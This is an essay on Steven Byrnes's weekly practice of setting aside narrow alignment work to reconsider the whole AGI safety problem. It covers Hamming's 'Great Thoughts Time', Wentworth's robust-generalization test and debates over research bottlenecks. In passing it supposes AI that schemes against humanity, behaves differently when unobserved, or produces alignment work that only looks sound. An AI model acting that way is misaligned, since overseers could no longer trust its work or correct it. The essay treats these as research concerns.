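# "Solve The Whole Problem Day": Setting Aside Time to Check Narrow Alignment Work Against the Whole Problem

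## Why researchers lose sight of the problem they set out to solve

"Solve The Whole Problem Day" is a habit that Steven Byrnes, an artificial intelligence (AI) safety researcher, described in August 2021. Once a week, he sets aside his detailed research and returns to the larger problem it is meant to help solve. He offered the habit as a productivity tip for researchers in any field, but it came out of AI alignment, where a day's work can be only distantly related to its purpose.

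AI alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue, and keep doing so as they grow more capable. Much of this work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could, like humans, invent science and engineering from scratch or found and run a company. Byrnes thinks human extinction is a real possibility if AGI goes wrong. The *whole problem* is the final goal that a researcher's work serves. Byrnes's goal is to make AGI safe and beneficial, but another person's might be to stop climate change or end animal suffering.

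Researchers can't work directly on a goal of that size, so they divide it into *subproblems*, narrower questions whose answers should help to solve the whole. One person looks for a way to read what happens inside a neural network, and another tests whether a model behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching. *How To Choose A Subproblem*, a general essay on mentoring junior researchers, explains why this division is unavoidable and why it is hard. Newcomers with olympiad medals and top marks have often never spent more than ten hours on a problem. They could quickly solve a list of 400 one-hour problems, but they struggle with one 400-hour problem. Nobody can write that list in advance, so they have to learn how to separate the next 20-hour problem from the larger one.

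A researcher commits to one piece before knowing what the other pieces will look like. They are guessing that it will fit, and weeks of careful work on it may do very little to test that guess.

According to the biography that accompanies his Foresight Institute talk, *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, Byrnes took a doctorate in physics at the University of California, Berkeley, and worked as a physicist in academia and industry before he turned to AGI safety, which he has since pursued as a research fellow at the Astera Institute. He studies *brain-like AGI*, his term for future AI that learns by algorithms similar to the human brain's. Engineers might build it by reverse-engineering the brain, or they might reinvent the same methods without looking at it. Byrnes does not recommend that anyone build such a system, but he thinks somebody should prepare for the possibility,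 and that preparation requires him to study neuroscience in depth.

### The stack

In programming, a stack is a record of the tasks a running program has started but not finished, each started for the sake of another. Byrnes uses the word for an ordered list of a researcher's goals, from the largest aim to the current task. His example, from an ordinary morning of his own, has five levels. Level 5 is ensuring a good future for life, and Levels 4 and 3 concern the problem of AGI itself. Levels 2 and 1, where Byrnes usually works, are neuroscience. Level 1 is reading a batch of articles about the nucleus incertus, a small region of the brainstem.

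Byrnes's theory of the brain connects levels 1 and 5, which otherwise seem unrelated. He argues that the brain runs a version of model-based reinforcement learning, a method in which a system builds a model of its world and uses it to choose actions that bring reward. A reward function determines what counts as reward, for instance that pain is bad and that eating when hungry is good. Byrnes places this function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and he traces all human desires back to it, including compassion. If engineers one day build AGI on similar principles, someone will have to write the code that gives it its motives, and an explanation of how the human brain produces kind motives might help. The nucleus incertus is in the brainstem, so it might be part of that explanation.

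The argument is reasonable, but it has several steps and any of them could be wrong. The nucleus incertus may have little to do with reward. The human reward function may teach engineers little about a safe artificial one, or AGI may turn out not to resemble the brain. If, purely for illustration, each of the four steps from Level 1 up to Level 5 has an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. Work at Level 1 that made the lowest step certain would raise this only to 51 per cent, because the remaining doubt is in steps that reading about the brainstem can't resolve. The calculation is stricter than real research, where a result can prove useful in a way nobody planned, but it shows roughly how little work at the lowest level can settle.

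### Two ways to fail

A researcher who spends all their time at the bottom level risks what Byrnes calls "losing the plot". They might find out exactly what the nucleus incertus does, but the answer wouldn't help with any of the higher-level problems. Someone who stays at the top level and thinks only about "making AGI safe" has nothing specific to read, measure or refute, and so probably learns nothing and makes no progress.

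The right course is somewhere between the two, but Byrnes argues that staying there takes deliberate effort. Left to his own inclinations, he says, he spends too much time at the bottom of the stack and too little higher up.

One likely reason is that researchers can get stuck on a narrow question without noticing, because they still produce notes, results and perhaps a publication. It is easier to notice being stuck on the whole problem, because there is nothing to show at the end of the week. In AI safety, the effect of a piece of work on the final outcome is very hard to measure, so a project can contribute nothing while the people on it see steady progress. Narrow questions are also more pleasant to work on, since researchers can be surer that an answer exists. For example, the nucleus incertus, a brain region, certainly does something, but nobody can promise that there is a method for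 controlling AGI.

Researchers' tastes may also matter. One admirer of Byrnes's advice had worked in corporate business intelligence, where every analysis fed some decision, and later began writing to experts in cost-effectiveness analysis. The experts cared intensely about the analysis but, beneath their diplomatic phrasing, hardly at all about whether it changed anybody's decision. The admirer guesses that most people who end up in frontier research do not much like going back over what it is for. This is one person's impression of a few correspondents, and Byrnes describes only his own case. Neither account shows how common the fault is, but they make it plausible that able people can have it for years without noticing.

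To counter this, Byrnes spends one day a week, usually Friday, near the top of the stack, questioning his assumptions and looking for what he has missed. He may then work down into details again, as long as he takes a new route and follows a rule against working on his usual subject.

### Hamming's Friday afternoons

Byrnes cites a precedent from Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, which the mathematician Richard Hamming joined in 1946. On 7 March 1986, Hamming gave a lecture to about 200 people at Bell Communications Research on why so few scientists make significant contributions. Much of the talk, transcribed as *You And Your Research* (Hamming, 1986), is about hard-working people who choose the wrong thing to work on.

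In its best-known story, Hamming had been eating lunch with the physicists, but he moved to the chemists' table after a Nobel Prize and promotions drew away the people he wanted to listen to. He asked the chemists, "What are the important problems of your field?" About a week later, he asked which important problems they were working on. Some time after that, he asked why they were doing their work at Bell Labs if it was not important and not likely to lead to anything important. The chemists stopped welcoming him, and he had to eat elsewhere.

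In the autumn one of the chemists, Dave McCall, stopped Hamming in the hall and told him that the remark had bothered him all summer. McCall had not changed his research, but he thought the exercise was well worthwhile. A couple of months later he was head of his department, and he later became a member of the National Academy of Engineering. Hamming said he had never heard the others at that table mentioned in scientific circles, and he thought this was because they were unable to ask themselves the question.

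The story is weaker evidence than Hamming suggested. McCall kept the same research, so the question cannot have helped by leading him to a better problem, at least not at first. He may have been the most ambitious person at the table, and his ambition could explain both why he worried about the question all summer and why he later succeeded. Still, alignment researchers now use the term *Hamming problem* for one of the most important problems in a field, and one of them, John Wentworth, uses Hamming's question in his advice on choosing what to work on.

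Hamming also asked himself the question on a schedule. At the urging of the statistician John Tukey and others, he adopted what he called "Great Thoughts Time". From Friday lunch onwards he would discuss only great thoughts, such as "What will be the role of computers in all of AT&T?" and "How will computers change science?" At the time, by his estimate, nine experiments in ten took place in the laboratory and one in ten on a computer. He told the company's vice presidents that the proportions would reverse, and they thought that he, as a mathematician, had a poor sense of reality. In the same address he predicted that more than half the people at Bell Labs would be working closely with computers before he left. In 1986 he pointed out that everyone in his audience had a terminal. He chose which forecasts to recall twenty or thirty years later and listed no misses, so they are weak evidence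 of how often his Friday afternoons produced anything.

Hamming estimated that this took 10 per cent of his working time. Besides forecasts, it gave him a check on his own direction. In his early days he had believed that the important work was in one area and had spent the whole week working in another. Once he saw this, he changed his work because, as he said, "I either had to change my goal or change what I did."

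Hamming thought that other people drifted in the same way. Scientists who kept their office doors closed got more done in the short term, but ten years later they no longer quite knew which problems were worth working on, and their effort had gone into things that were slightly beside the point. He admitted that he could not prove which caused which. He also repeated a story from a friend at Los Alamos, though he did not vouch for it. In the story, a group at Berkeley had gathered data that would have revealed nuclear fission, but they were busy building more equipment and did not get round to analysing the data, and scientists in Europe made the discovery instead.

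Hamming counted a problem as important only if "you have a reasonable attack", so he was not advising researchers simply to work on the biggest problem available. He said that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity during his time there, although success with any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize and any sum of money one cared to name. He did not consider them important problems because nobody had a way to begin. Elsewhere in the lecture, he said that most great scientists keep in mind between 10 and 20 important problems for which they are still looking for an attack. Read strictly, this conflicts with his definition. The sensible way to combine the two remarks is to keep the large problems in mind all the time, and to drop other work for one of them when a new idea offers a way to start.

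Hamming's condition explains why a researcher has to move from the whole problem to a subproblem. Making AGI safe matters enormously, but nobody can start on it as a single task, whereas they can start on a subproblem. Hamming had watched famous colleagues refuse to work on smaller problems. After winning the Nobel Prize for the transistor, Walter Brattain "could only work on great problems", and Hamming thought the same thing happened to Shannon after information theory. Such people stopped planting "the little acorns from which the mighty oak trees grow" and tried to get the big result at once.

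The lecture also contains advice that seems to conflict with a compulsory weekly break. Hamming held that good ideas come from the subconscious, and that a scientist with a really important problem should let nothing else become the centre of attention, so that the subconscious works only on that problem. But this advice was for people who already have the right problem, and he used his Friday afternoons to try to make sure that he did.

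Byrnes sets aside a full day, rather than Hamming's half day, and uses it differently. Hamming surveyed whole fields to see where they were going, so that he could move to where the important work would be. Byrnes already has a problem to work on, and on a Friday he looks for a mistake in his current approach or for an approach he has not tried.

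## How to run the day

Byrnes prepares for Solve The Whole Problem Day during the rest of the week. He keeps a separate section of his to-do list for things he wants to try, so he doesn't have to spend the morning looking for something to do. Good entries are questions that his ordinary work raises but never answers. His review of 2025, *My AGI safety research*, contains several of about the right size. One is whether he should worry mainly about an AGI that schemes to wipe out humanity or about one that goes wrong through subtler philosophical mistakes. Another is what he hopes developers will do with AGI once they have it. A third is why many of his colleagues put humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, at 50 per cent or more, when he is much more pessimistic.

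On the day itself, Byrnes bans his usual subject with the rule "No neuroscience", though he admits to pleading with himself for exceptions. The ban is easy to check, whereas if he had only told himself to think about the big picture, he could argue that one more article on the brainstem counted. It also forces him to move up from Levels 1 and 2 of his stack to Levels 3 and 4. Other researchers would ban whatever fills their other four days, which for someone who runs experiments on neural networks might be writing code.

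The ban on neuroscience is not enough by itself. Byrnes doesn't count answering email or commenting on other people's blog posts, even when they involve no neuroscience, because they usually have nothing to do with the whole problem. He also treats his weekly to-do list cleanup as a separate job and does it on another day, because it involves putting tasks in order without questioning the reasons for them, and he wants to question those reasons on Fridays.

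He starts near the top of the stack, often by reading somebody who shares none of his assumptions, immediate goals or vocabulary, and trying to learn something from it. A close colleague might find a mistake in one of his arguments, but would probably accept the same premises.

After that he can go back down into detail, provided he takes a different branch. Each goal on the stack could have led to several subproblems, and his usual work follows only one of them. For Byrnes, the goal of making AGI safe leads to neuroscience by way of human motives, but it also leads to the question of how developers could test a reward function before they trust a powerful system with it. He could spend a Friday afternoon on the details of that question, and they might be as technical as his usual work. One reader compared the process to a search algorithm, which should continue from whichever point looks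 closest to the goal. People tend to make that estimate only for points near where they already are, and going back up forces them to make it for branches they left long ago.

Byrnes is happy to think about the whole problem on other days too. He is correcting a bias in his own habits and sees no danger of overcorrecting.

### Why he wants to skip it

Byrnes starts practically every one of these days dreading it, annoyed and strongly tempted to skip it, but he ends it delighted with what he has done. He gives three reasons for his reluctance.

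One obstacle is interrupted curiosity. He is usually in the middle of something, such as finding out what the nucleus incertus does, and has to wait until Monday to continue. His normal rules for ordering tasks also favor carrying on, because he will have to answer the question eventually, he is keen to do it now, the context is fresh in his mind, and nothing on the whole-problem list is urgent. But all of this will be just as true next Friday. His current work will always be fresher than what he has left alone, and a question like whether AGI will resemble the brain never has a deadline. A researcher who decides week by week could therefore postpone the day indefinitely, with a sensible reason each time. A fixed day avoids the decision. The researcher loses some momentum, but a note on Thursday evening about where the work stopped should recover part of it.

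Byrnes also prefers problems that he knows have answers. Some of his ordinary tasks involve trying a method that may fail, but he can cross the task off once he finds out whether it worked. When he gets stuck on a problem like reading the inner workings of an AGI, he can't tell whether the fault is his or no solution exists. In his review of 2025, he added that neuroscience has a lot of existing experimental evidence, and that its puzzles are small gaps in what he thinks he understands. In alignment he has much less evidence and understanding to work from, partly because brain-like AGI doesn't exist yet. To keep his spirits up that year, he listed things he knew that he hadn't known in 2024. Such a list would suit a Friday, since the day's only result may be that a researcher has stopped believing something.

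The last source of reluctance is the effort of reading people who think differently. Byrnes has comfortable ways of thinking about how his work fits into the larger picture. Leaving them is sometimes fun, but it can also be "a really long hard dense slog with no reward at the end". This is his most reasonable complaint, because some of that reading is wasted effort. But unfamiliar vocabulary is tiring whether or not the argument is good, so he can't use his tiredness to decide what to skip.

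### A solution sketch

Byrnes doesn't ask for a written document, but a researcher who wants a stricter exercise can write a solution sketch, a rough account of how someone might solve the whole problem, with its gaps and assumptions marked. His review of 2025 contains the material for one and serves here as an illustration, though he doesn't suggest using it for a day's exercise. The review came from a year's work on alignment, and he had been thinking about its two plans since at least 2022. In a single Friday, a researcher could write down what they already believe and perhaps change a line or two.

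A sketch should explain how the work would make a difference. Byrnes imagines future researchers who are inventing brain-like AGI and have a slot in their code labelled "reward function". At first they try obvious functions, and when the system misbehaves they turn it off, fix the problem and try again. Once the system is capable enough, this method becomes catastrophically dangerous. If the researchers notice in time, they may search the literature for a reward function that still works, and Byrnes wants them to find one. A sketch should state the assumption that they will notice in time, because no discovery about the brain can ensure it.

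In the first plan, developers directly shape the AGI's desires so that it wants something specific and acceptable, such as to be subservient, to follow the law or to invent a better solar cell. They plant the desire at some point in its development and hope that it lasts. Neuroscience can help by explaining how a brain-like learner comes to want things, so that developers know where to intervene, but it doesn't have to explain compassion. Byrnes worries most about what happens afterwards, when the system keeps learning and has to extend its concepts to situations unlike those in its training. For example, an AGI that wants to follow the law may think of an action that no legislator ever imagined, and its developers can't be sure what following the law will then mean to it. Byrnes is also unnerved that the AGI's motives would work unlike those of any agent that has ever existed. He then asks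 whether desires planted at one time will still be good ones much later and, if not, what anyone can do about it. He wrote two posts on this in 2025 and is not sure he still agrees with everything in the second.

The second plan intervenes a step earlier, on the reward function from which the desires develop. The goal is an AGI that turns out wise and kind, as at least a few humans do. The plan depends on neuroscience, because developers would reverse-engineer human social instincts and build them, or something inspired by them, into the AGI. In 2025 Byrnes published accounts of two candidate drives, "Sympathy Reward" and "Approval Reward". He links Sympathy Reward to both compassion and dehumanization, and Approval Reward to both norm enforcement and status-seeking, so a faithful copy of human instincts would not be purely kind.

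He argues that the second plan could work in principle. If humans can develop a system that leads to a good future, then sufficiently human-like AGIs presumably can too, and if humans can't, there is no hope anyway. His main worry is that an AGI might resemble humans in its instincts but differ in everything else. Human instincts may have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed, lives in a human society and is held in check by a balance of power. These conditions would have to last for as long as the AGI ran, and he doubts that developers could provide them. His next question is what an AGI with something like human social instincts would do, and at the end of 2025 he did not know.

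Byrnes thinks both plans have severe and possibly unsolvable problems. He has also come to see the plans as two points on a spectrum. In his analogy, the AGI's desires are a boat, and the reward function is a radio beacon that developers can steer towards. The beacon stands on jagged rocks, which represent the unintended ways an AGI will find to score well if it pursues the reward function too exactly. If the developers stop steering, the boat drifts, and they don't know where the currents will take it. He says this view did not help him much, because he dislikes the whole spectrum.

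Even a discouraging sketch can be useful, because it shows what the lowest-level work depends on. Reading about the nucleus incertus might matter a lot to the second plan and very little to the first. If Byrnes became convinced that nobody could give an AGI the social conditions its instincts need, he would lose most of his reason for the reading, however well it was going. To judge this kind of dependence, a researcher can use John Wentworth's test of robust generalization and check whether a partial solution stays useful under most ways of solving the hardest part.

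### Testing one assumption

Byrnes built both plans for an AGI that learns roughly as the brain does. In December 2025 he guessed that training methods like those used for large language models (LLMs), the technology in chatbots such as ChatGPT, would plateau before they reached AGI. By AGI he meant something closer to a new species, intelligent enough to run the world without human help. He still expected LLMs to become more useful as tools, and he joked about the obvious objection that they had not plateaued yet.

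The guess is a good test case for a Friday because nothing he reads about the brainstem would make him revisit it, while AI research in 2026 gave him plenty of reason to. According to *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry, in May. Two AI-derived results in cryptanalysis from Anthropic followed in July, and ten new mathematical results from OpenAI in August. The essay still judged AI models to be nowhere near as capable as experienced mathematicians. Also in August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that Anthropic's model Claude had made a major advance on the distribution of prime numbers, but that the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in mathematics, was no closer to a solution. By the end of November, the Riemann hypothesis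 had been proved with AI.

Broader measures don't show a plateau either. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared real progress with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. On quantitative measures, they put progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace in February, and about 75 per cent in a preliminary update in July. The scenario's pace is so fast that progress at these rates is still fast.

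In June 2026, Byrnes wrote that he regretted using the word "plateau". He pointed out that each version of the chess program Stockfish easily beats the one before, yet chess engines are not going to take over the world. He said he should have written that LLMs might keep improving at some things but would always be bad at others, and that those others were important enough to stop LLMs from becoming transformative. He said this also applied to LLMs with far more reinforcement learning. In particular, he expects LLMs always to be worse than humans at the research needed to invent a new kind of AI, though he thinks they will help with it in the way that good software tools do. On 4 December 2026, he repeated in *My AGI safety research* (2026), his review of that year, that the brain's learning algorithm is more powerful than LLMs.

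The mathematical results do not refute him, since he had predicted amazing tools all along. But the June version is harder to test than the December one, because he can count any new success among the things LLMs happen to be good at. It needs specific predictions of what LLMs will fail to do. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *AI #197*, rejects that approach. He expects AI to gain abilities in ways nobody considered in advance, and thinks anyone who limits it to a fixed list of abilities is starting from a bad premise.

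Byrnes has at least made one such prediction, about inventing new kinds of AI, and the mathematics is relevant to it. Ruthenis suggests in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* that if LLMs can do ever more conceptually original work in mathematics, they may be able to do it elsewhere, including in inventing AI methods beyond today's. Much then depends on whether settling a famous conjecture takes the same kind of originality as inventing a new kind of AI. A conjecture is stated precisely, and mathematicians can check a proof of it. A researcher looking for a new kind of AI has no such statement to start from, although experiments would show whether the result worked. The year's proofs should make Byrnes less confident that LLMs will always be worse than humans at this research, but they don't show that an LLM could run the world. It is hard to say exactly how much they weaken his view, because he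 has never published his full case for it and doesn't plan to.

Byrnes can still work out what would change lower down the stack if he were wrong. If LLMs invented brain-like AGI or sped up its invention, he would have less time to finish his research, but it would keep its value, because he thinks it matters little for technical alignment who invents the next kind of AI. It would be much worse for him if the first AGI were an LLM with extra parts. A reader of *Foom and Doom 1*, Byrnes's 2025 post about his expectations, thought this likely. *My research agenda and work* describes a research programme based on the same bet. It looks at how developers might add continuous learning and executive function to LLMs, and plans for the alignment problems this would create, while allowing that Byrnes's scenario could happen first. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes Byrnes as believing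 that nobody can turn the later stages of LLM training into real continual learning. That makes the rival programme good reading for one of his Fridays, since it shares his aim but rejects one of his main premises.

AGI may not be far away even if Byrnes is right about LLMs. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that the key question is how much of a new paradigm AGI would need. Byrnes thinks researchers should already be preparing. The next kind of AI may have been in development for a decade without anyone noticing, and he guesses that once it does something obviously impressive, people will have two years at most. He also has a reason for his research that doesn't depend on this guess. Nobody knows which kind of algorithm will lead to AGI, so different researchers should prepare for different kinds, and far fewer are preparing for his.

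### Checking when something happens

In 2021 a commenter on Byrnes's post described checking the larger goals whenever something significant happens in the work under them, instead of setting aside a day. If a method fails and a slightly different one would achieve a slightly different result, the commenter asks before switching whether the new result would still serve the higher-level goals, and whether the failure means that something is wrong with the approach at one of those levels. The commenter also checks after a success, because it has taught them something new, and when a task takes much longer than expected. They set deadlines, even artificial ones, and write down the goal at each level as a reminder of how the current task began.

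Checking at natural breaks in the work helps a researcher notice gradual substitution as it happens. A researcher might find too little data on the nucleus incertus and switch to a better-studied neighbouring region. The new project is equally good brainstem research, but it may have nothing to do with kind motives. By Friday, the switch may feel so natural that the researcher doesn't think to question it. These checks also interrupt curiosity less than a fixed day does.

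Byrnes had a similar experience in 2025. He had planned to write about a world with several competing AGIs, and had many notes but was still confused about the topic. By then, writing *Foom and Doom 1* had made him more confident that a single superintelligence would dominate, so he dropped the question as probably moot.

A weekly day catches problems that no event in the work would reveal. A project can go smoothly and finish on time even after the reason for doing it has gone. Byrnes's own work wouldn't reveal the problem with his assumption about LLMs, because the evidence against it comes from other people's research. The commenter's checks lead researchers back up the branch they are already on, and give them no particular reason to read a stranger's work or start down a different branch. The checks also depend on someone absorbed in a problem noticing that something significant has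 happened. But a weekly day takes up a fifth of the working week even when nothing has changed. A researcher could easily combine the weekly day with the commenter's checks, and the written goals would give them something definite to question on a Friday.

Neither routine helps much when a researcher reaches the top of the stack and has no ideas. In 2025 Byrnes started using what he calls "self-dialogues" when he was stuck, and found them surprisingly useful for thinking things through. A researcher could try this with the assumption about LLMs, writing one speaker who thinks the year's proofs have refuted it and another who must name in advance a result that would change their mind.

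## How to test whether a subproblem still serves the whole

After spending Friday on the whole problem, a researcher needs more than a feeling of relevance to decide whether to continue their narrow project. In February 2025, John Wentworth proposed a test that starts from the *bottleneck*, the hardest or most resource-intensive part of a problem, whose solution determines what the other parts look like.

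### The drive to Los Angeles

Wentworth presents the test as a story. In the days before online maps, seven friends must plan a drive from a car park in San Francisco to a hotel in Los Angeles. Alice takes on the bottleneck, the choice of main road, and eventually settles on the I-5, an inland highway. Meanwhile, the other six each try to make a little progress on the rest of the route.

Four of the friends waste their time. One finds a route from Monterey to San Luis Obispo because San Luis Obispo is much closer to Los Angeles, but the I-5 doesn't pass through that area. Another starts at the car park and looks for roads going south and slightly east, but the fastest plan is to drive east first to reach the I-5. A third works backwards from the hotel and fails in much the same way, though by luck comes close. The fourth realizes they will need petrol and finds a station about halfway, in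 Paso Robles, but that is near the coast, so the friends fill up on the I-5 instead.

The other two do better. One buys snacks, which are useful on any route. The last, "The One Who Actually Thought This Through A Bit", expects Alice's decision to change everybody else's task, so she looks for a part of the trip that won't change much. She notices that only a couple of easy passes cross the mountains north of Los Angeles, one for the I-5 and one for Route 1 on the coast, and she works out how to reach the hotel from both. When Alice announces the I-5, the directions for the final stretch are already done.

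The four who failed weren't stupid, and the friends did need petrol, but each of the four had guessed part of Alice's answer without noticing. The successful planner wrote directions from the coast road that the friends never needed. She accepted that waste to be ready for either decision.

### Robust generalization

Wentworth requires *robust generalization*, which means a partial solution has to stay useful under most ways of solving the bottleneck. The requirement doesn't apply to Alice, because she is working on the bottleneck itself. That part takes the most work, so if her answer ruins a friend's work, it is easier to redo the friend's work than hers. It would be absurd to choose the highway to suit a petrol station when the friends can easily find another station. Someone who picks a modest side problem has to meet the requirement without knowing how the bottleneck will be solved.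 If they fail, Wentworth warns, "your contribution will not be small; it will be completely worthless".

To apply the test, a researcher names the bottleneck, lists the ways somebody might solve it, and checks whether the current project would still be useful with each one. If the project fits only one solution, the researcher should broaden it or have a good reason to bet on that solution.

Some invented numbers illustrate how good the reason has to be. Suppose narrow planning saves ten hours if Alice picks the one route it fits, and nothing otherwise. General planning saves only four hours, but it fits 95 per cent of the possible routes.

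| | Narrow piece | General piece |
|---|---|---|
| One route has a 65% chance, and the narrow piece fits it | 0.65 × 10 = 6.5 hours | 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 hours |
| Ten routes are equally likely | 0.10 × 10 = 1 hour | 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 hours |

With these numbers, the narrow piece is the better choice whenever its route has more than a 38 per cent chance. The 65 per cent figure comes from a commenter, who argued that someone that confident in the I-5 could sensibly plan for it, as long as they kept track of the bet and were willing to switch. Wentworth agreed, but replied that the difficult case is when there are a huge number of options and nobody knows what they are. The table's second row favours the narrow piece in that case, because it assumes that the piece's route is on the list of options.

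The estimate also depends on what counts as useful. One commenter measured generality by the chance that a piece ends up in the final solution, while another preferred the chance that later work uses it. The second commenter thought a project was worth a person's time if it had a 20 per cent chance of being used in later work, but set the threshold at only 1 per cent for ending up in the final solution.

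The calculation changes again for a group. If there really are ten equally likely routes, ten people who each prepare a different one will save ten hours for certain, whereas ten people who all buy the same snacks save little more than the 3.8 hours a single buyer would. One critic feared that Wentworth's advice would lead most researchers to buy snacks. Another pointed out that computer scientists often make progress on intractable problems by assuming extra structure and settling for a less general solution. Narrow bets that look poor for each individual can therefore be reasonable for a field, as long as people bet on different things.

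Wentworth had used an earlier form of the test on himself. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022), he advised researchers in poorly understood fields to look for "robust bottlenecks", subproblems that stand in the way of many plans. His example is someone in 1940 who wants to build an amplifier out of solid materials, which nobody had done. Any detailed plan would probably have failed, but building prototypes quickly, finding ways to see the electric fields and charges inside a material, and tracking down the cause of every odd result would have helped under most plans. Those habits might have revealed the importance of very pure silicon, or of the surfaces where different materials meet.

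He had planned to align AI with human values, but switched his target to corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it, after coming to think it was probably a better aim. He kept most of his research agenda because he had chosen to study how minds form abstractions, which he thought both plans needed.

This is encouraging but weak evidence, since Wentworth was judging his own work, and someone who enjoys studying abstraction may find that every plan requires it. *What just happened?*, a later essay on the history of alignment research, warns that the future could go in so many ways that people can easily find one in which their favourite project matters. Wentworth did suggest an outside check. If a bottleneck is robust, people with different agendas should keep running into it. He said that two other alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, had arrived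 at the same cluster of problems within about a year. A simpler precaution is to have somebody else write the list of routes.

### Finding the hard part

Applying the test requires knowing what the bottleneck is. Wentworth addressed this in 2022 in a set of principles for judging alignment projects, which he said captured about 80 per cent of what he looked for. The principle he thought most important for new researchers was to work on the Hamming problems directly. He said people commonly avoid these problems by proposing to leave the hard parts to a future AI, arguing that there is no time for them, or recruiting newcomers in the hope that one of them will do the work. He admitted that these were not the most charitable summaries.

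In his account, a hard part is a constraint that researchers repeatedly hit and have no idea how to get past. If a problem looks fairly solvable, it probably isn't a hard part. His examples are understanding agency in general and understanding what happens inside a neural network. Bad ideas help researchers find such constraints, because several unrelated proposals may all fail at the same point. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he wrote that the field concentrates on easy problems partly because it attracts people who work on them and partly because researchers flinch away from the hard ones.

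Tsvibt's *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* recommends taking a full proposal for a safe AGI, working out why it must fail, and then doing the same with four more. Tsvibt advises beginners to use full proposals because someone who examines only components won't learn to spot a shell game, in which a proposal seems to remove a difficulty but only moves it elsewhere. Tsvibt also recommends alternating between details and the big picture, and testing key assumptions early, since a wrong one rules out a whole area of investigation for as long as the researcher holds it. The advice comes from about a decade of work on the problem, but Tsvibt gives no evidence for it.

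Another of Wentworth's principles that bears on the whole problem is to have an intuitive story of what the research is looking for. Without one, he thinks, researchers end up cataloguing patterns and lose track of the goal. His example was a project on modularity, the tendency of some networks to divide into parts that exchange little information. In the story, each part can change a great deal inside without affecting the others, so a modular network should have many settings that work equally well. A commenter objected that the same argument applies to an undivided network if it is treated as a single part. This exposed a missing step, which the commenter could find only because the story was definite enough to attack. Wentworth says that a story can guide research even if it turns out to be wrong. Another commenter sensibly added that researchers shouldn't accept just any story to satisfy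 the rule.

The same commenter asked what to do if a hard part is impossible, and suggested trying to prove that it is, which is still a way of working on it. In theoretical computer science, such a proof often rules out only one formulation of a problem and shows researchers how to restate it. A proof that ruled out more would also be valuable, because everyone could stop trying that approach.

Others worried that the principle would push people to seek difficulty for its own sake. One commenter proposed choosing the easiest overall path to a good outcome, then working on its hardest necessary steps. Wentworth replied that those steps were exactly what he meant by Hamming problems.

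### Whether AI safety has a bottleneck

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, objected to the parable itself. He argued that in many fields most work makes small components slightly better, and that the gains are mostly independent and multiply together. To illustrate with invented numbers, if five parts of a system each improve by 10 per cent, the whole improves by about 61 per cent (1.1⁵ − 1), without anyone having to wait for Alice. The fields he named include medicine, education, computer chess and the improvement of today's AI models. He accepted that a paradigm change can make earlier work worthless and that each of these fields has had one. But such changes are often rare, and he didn't think it obvious that AI safety would have one before AIs made human researchers obsolete.

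Wentworth answered that only small problems remain in those fields because somebody has already solved the central one. A mechanical engineer's comments suggest that both descriptions can fit one field at different times. In robotics, gearboxes were once a major obstacle, but engineers now only refine them. The obstacle later became processor speed or motor power, and is now mostly batteries and machine vision.

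Wentworth thinks AI safety is certain to go through a change of paradigm before superintelligence. He also thinks it shouldn't matter whether the change comes before or after AIs take over the research, because people can't safely hand over the research until they have solved the core of the problem. The first reason is "slop", meaning work that looks fine on a shallow review but isn't. If people can't tell whether an AI's alignment research will hold for later and very different systems, they can't tell whether to rely on it. The second is that the first AI will build more powerful successors, which also have to stay aligned. Wentworth considers dealing with these two difficulties to be the core problem.

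Greenblatt replied that people could judge an AI by other evidence, such as its general judgement and taste, without checking whether its alignment research would generalize. He guessed that careful, laborious use of current methods could reduce the risk from a handover to superintelligence to perhaps 25 per cent. Wentworth found this very hard to believe, but conceded that somebody could try to take today's methods as far as they would go and reject every chance to change paradigm.

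Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind disputes that his company's plan is to have AIs do its alignment homework. He compares using AIs for research to hiring people, ideally more competent than oneself, but says the risks are more severe with AIs. One risk he lists is hiring somebody whose work looks good only because the employer is bad at evaluating it, which is very close to Wentworth's worry about slop. Employers do manage to trust specialists whose work they can't fully check, but they rely on long experience of how people behave. Nobody has that experience with a new kind of AI, so although the comparison makes a gradual handover easier to imagine, it doesn't show that the handover would be safe.

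A researcher has to take some position on the disagreement between Greenblatt and Wentworth before using the test. A method that improves only today's systems may be a good project if Greenblatt is right, but it probably doesn't serve the whole problem if Wentworth is.

### Work with no foreseeable use

Kaj Sotala, another commenter, agreed that many projects would turn out to be useless but denied that this made them a collective mistake. One might unexpectedly solve the bottleneck, he argued, or several together might help someone else solve it. He had often been glad to find old research on an obscure subject when he suddenly needed it.

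Wentworth replied that the future is hard to predict, but not so hard that we should consider every project equally promising. He thought much research is predictably worthless, and that the old results people later find useful will mostly be the general ones. He also suspected that arguments like Sotala's appeal to people because they want to believe all research is valuable.

Sotala agreed that this was often so, but described an opposite temptation. In AI safety circles, he said, everyone wants to synthesize across disciplines and solve key bottlenecks, but few want to collect the facts that such work depends on. He imagined a science in which theories earn more prestige than observations. Past a certain point, another theorist adds little, because there are only so many observations to build theories on and someone else would have found the next theory anyway. People still benefit personally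 from becoming theorists, even though science would gain more if they became observers. Sotala said he didn't know whether the real balance leaned that way.

Another commenter brought up penicillin and radioactivity, which scientists discovered after noticing mould in a dish and fog on photographic film. Those cases are a good reason to follow up surprises, but nobody could have used them to choose a project in advance. The microscope is a better example of predictable usefulness, because it proved valuable to medicine whatever the diseases turned out to be.

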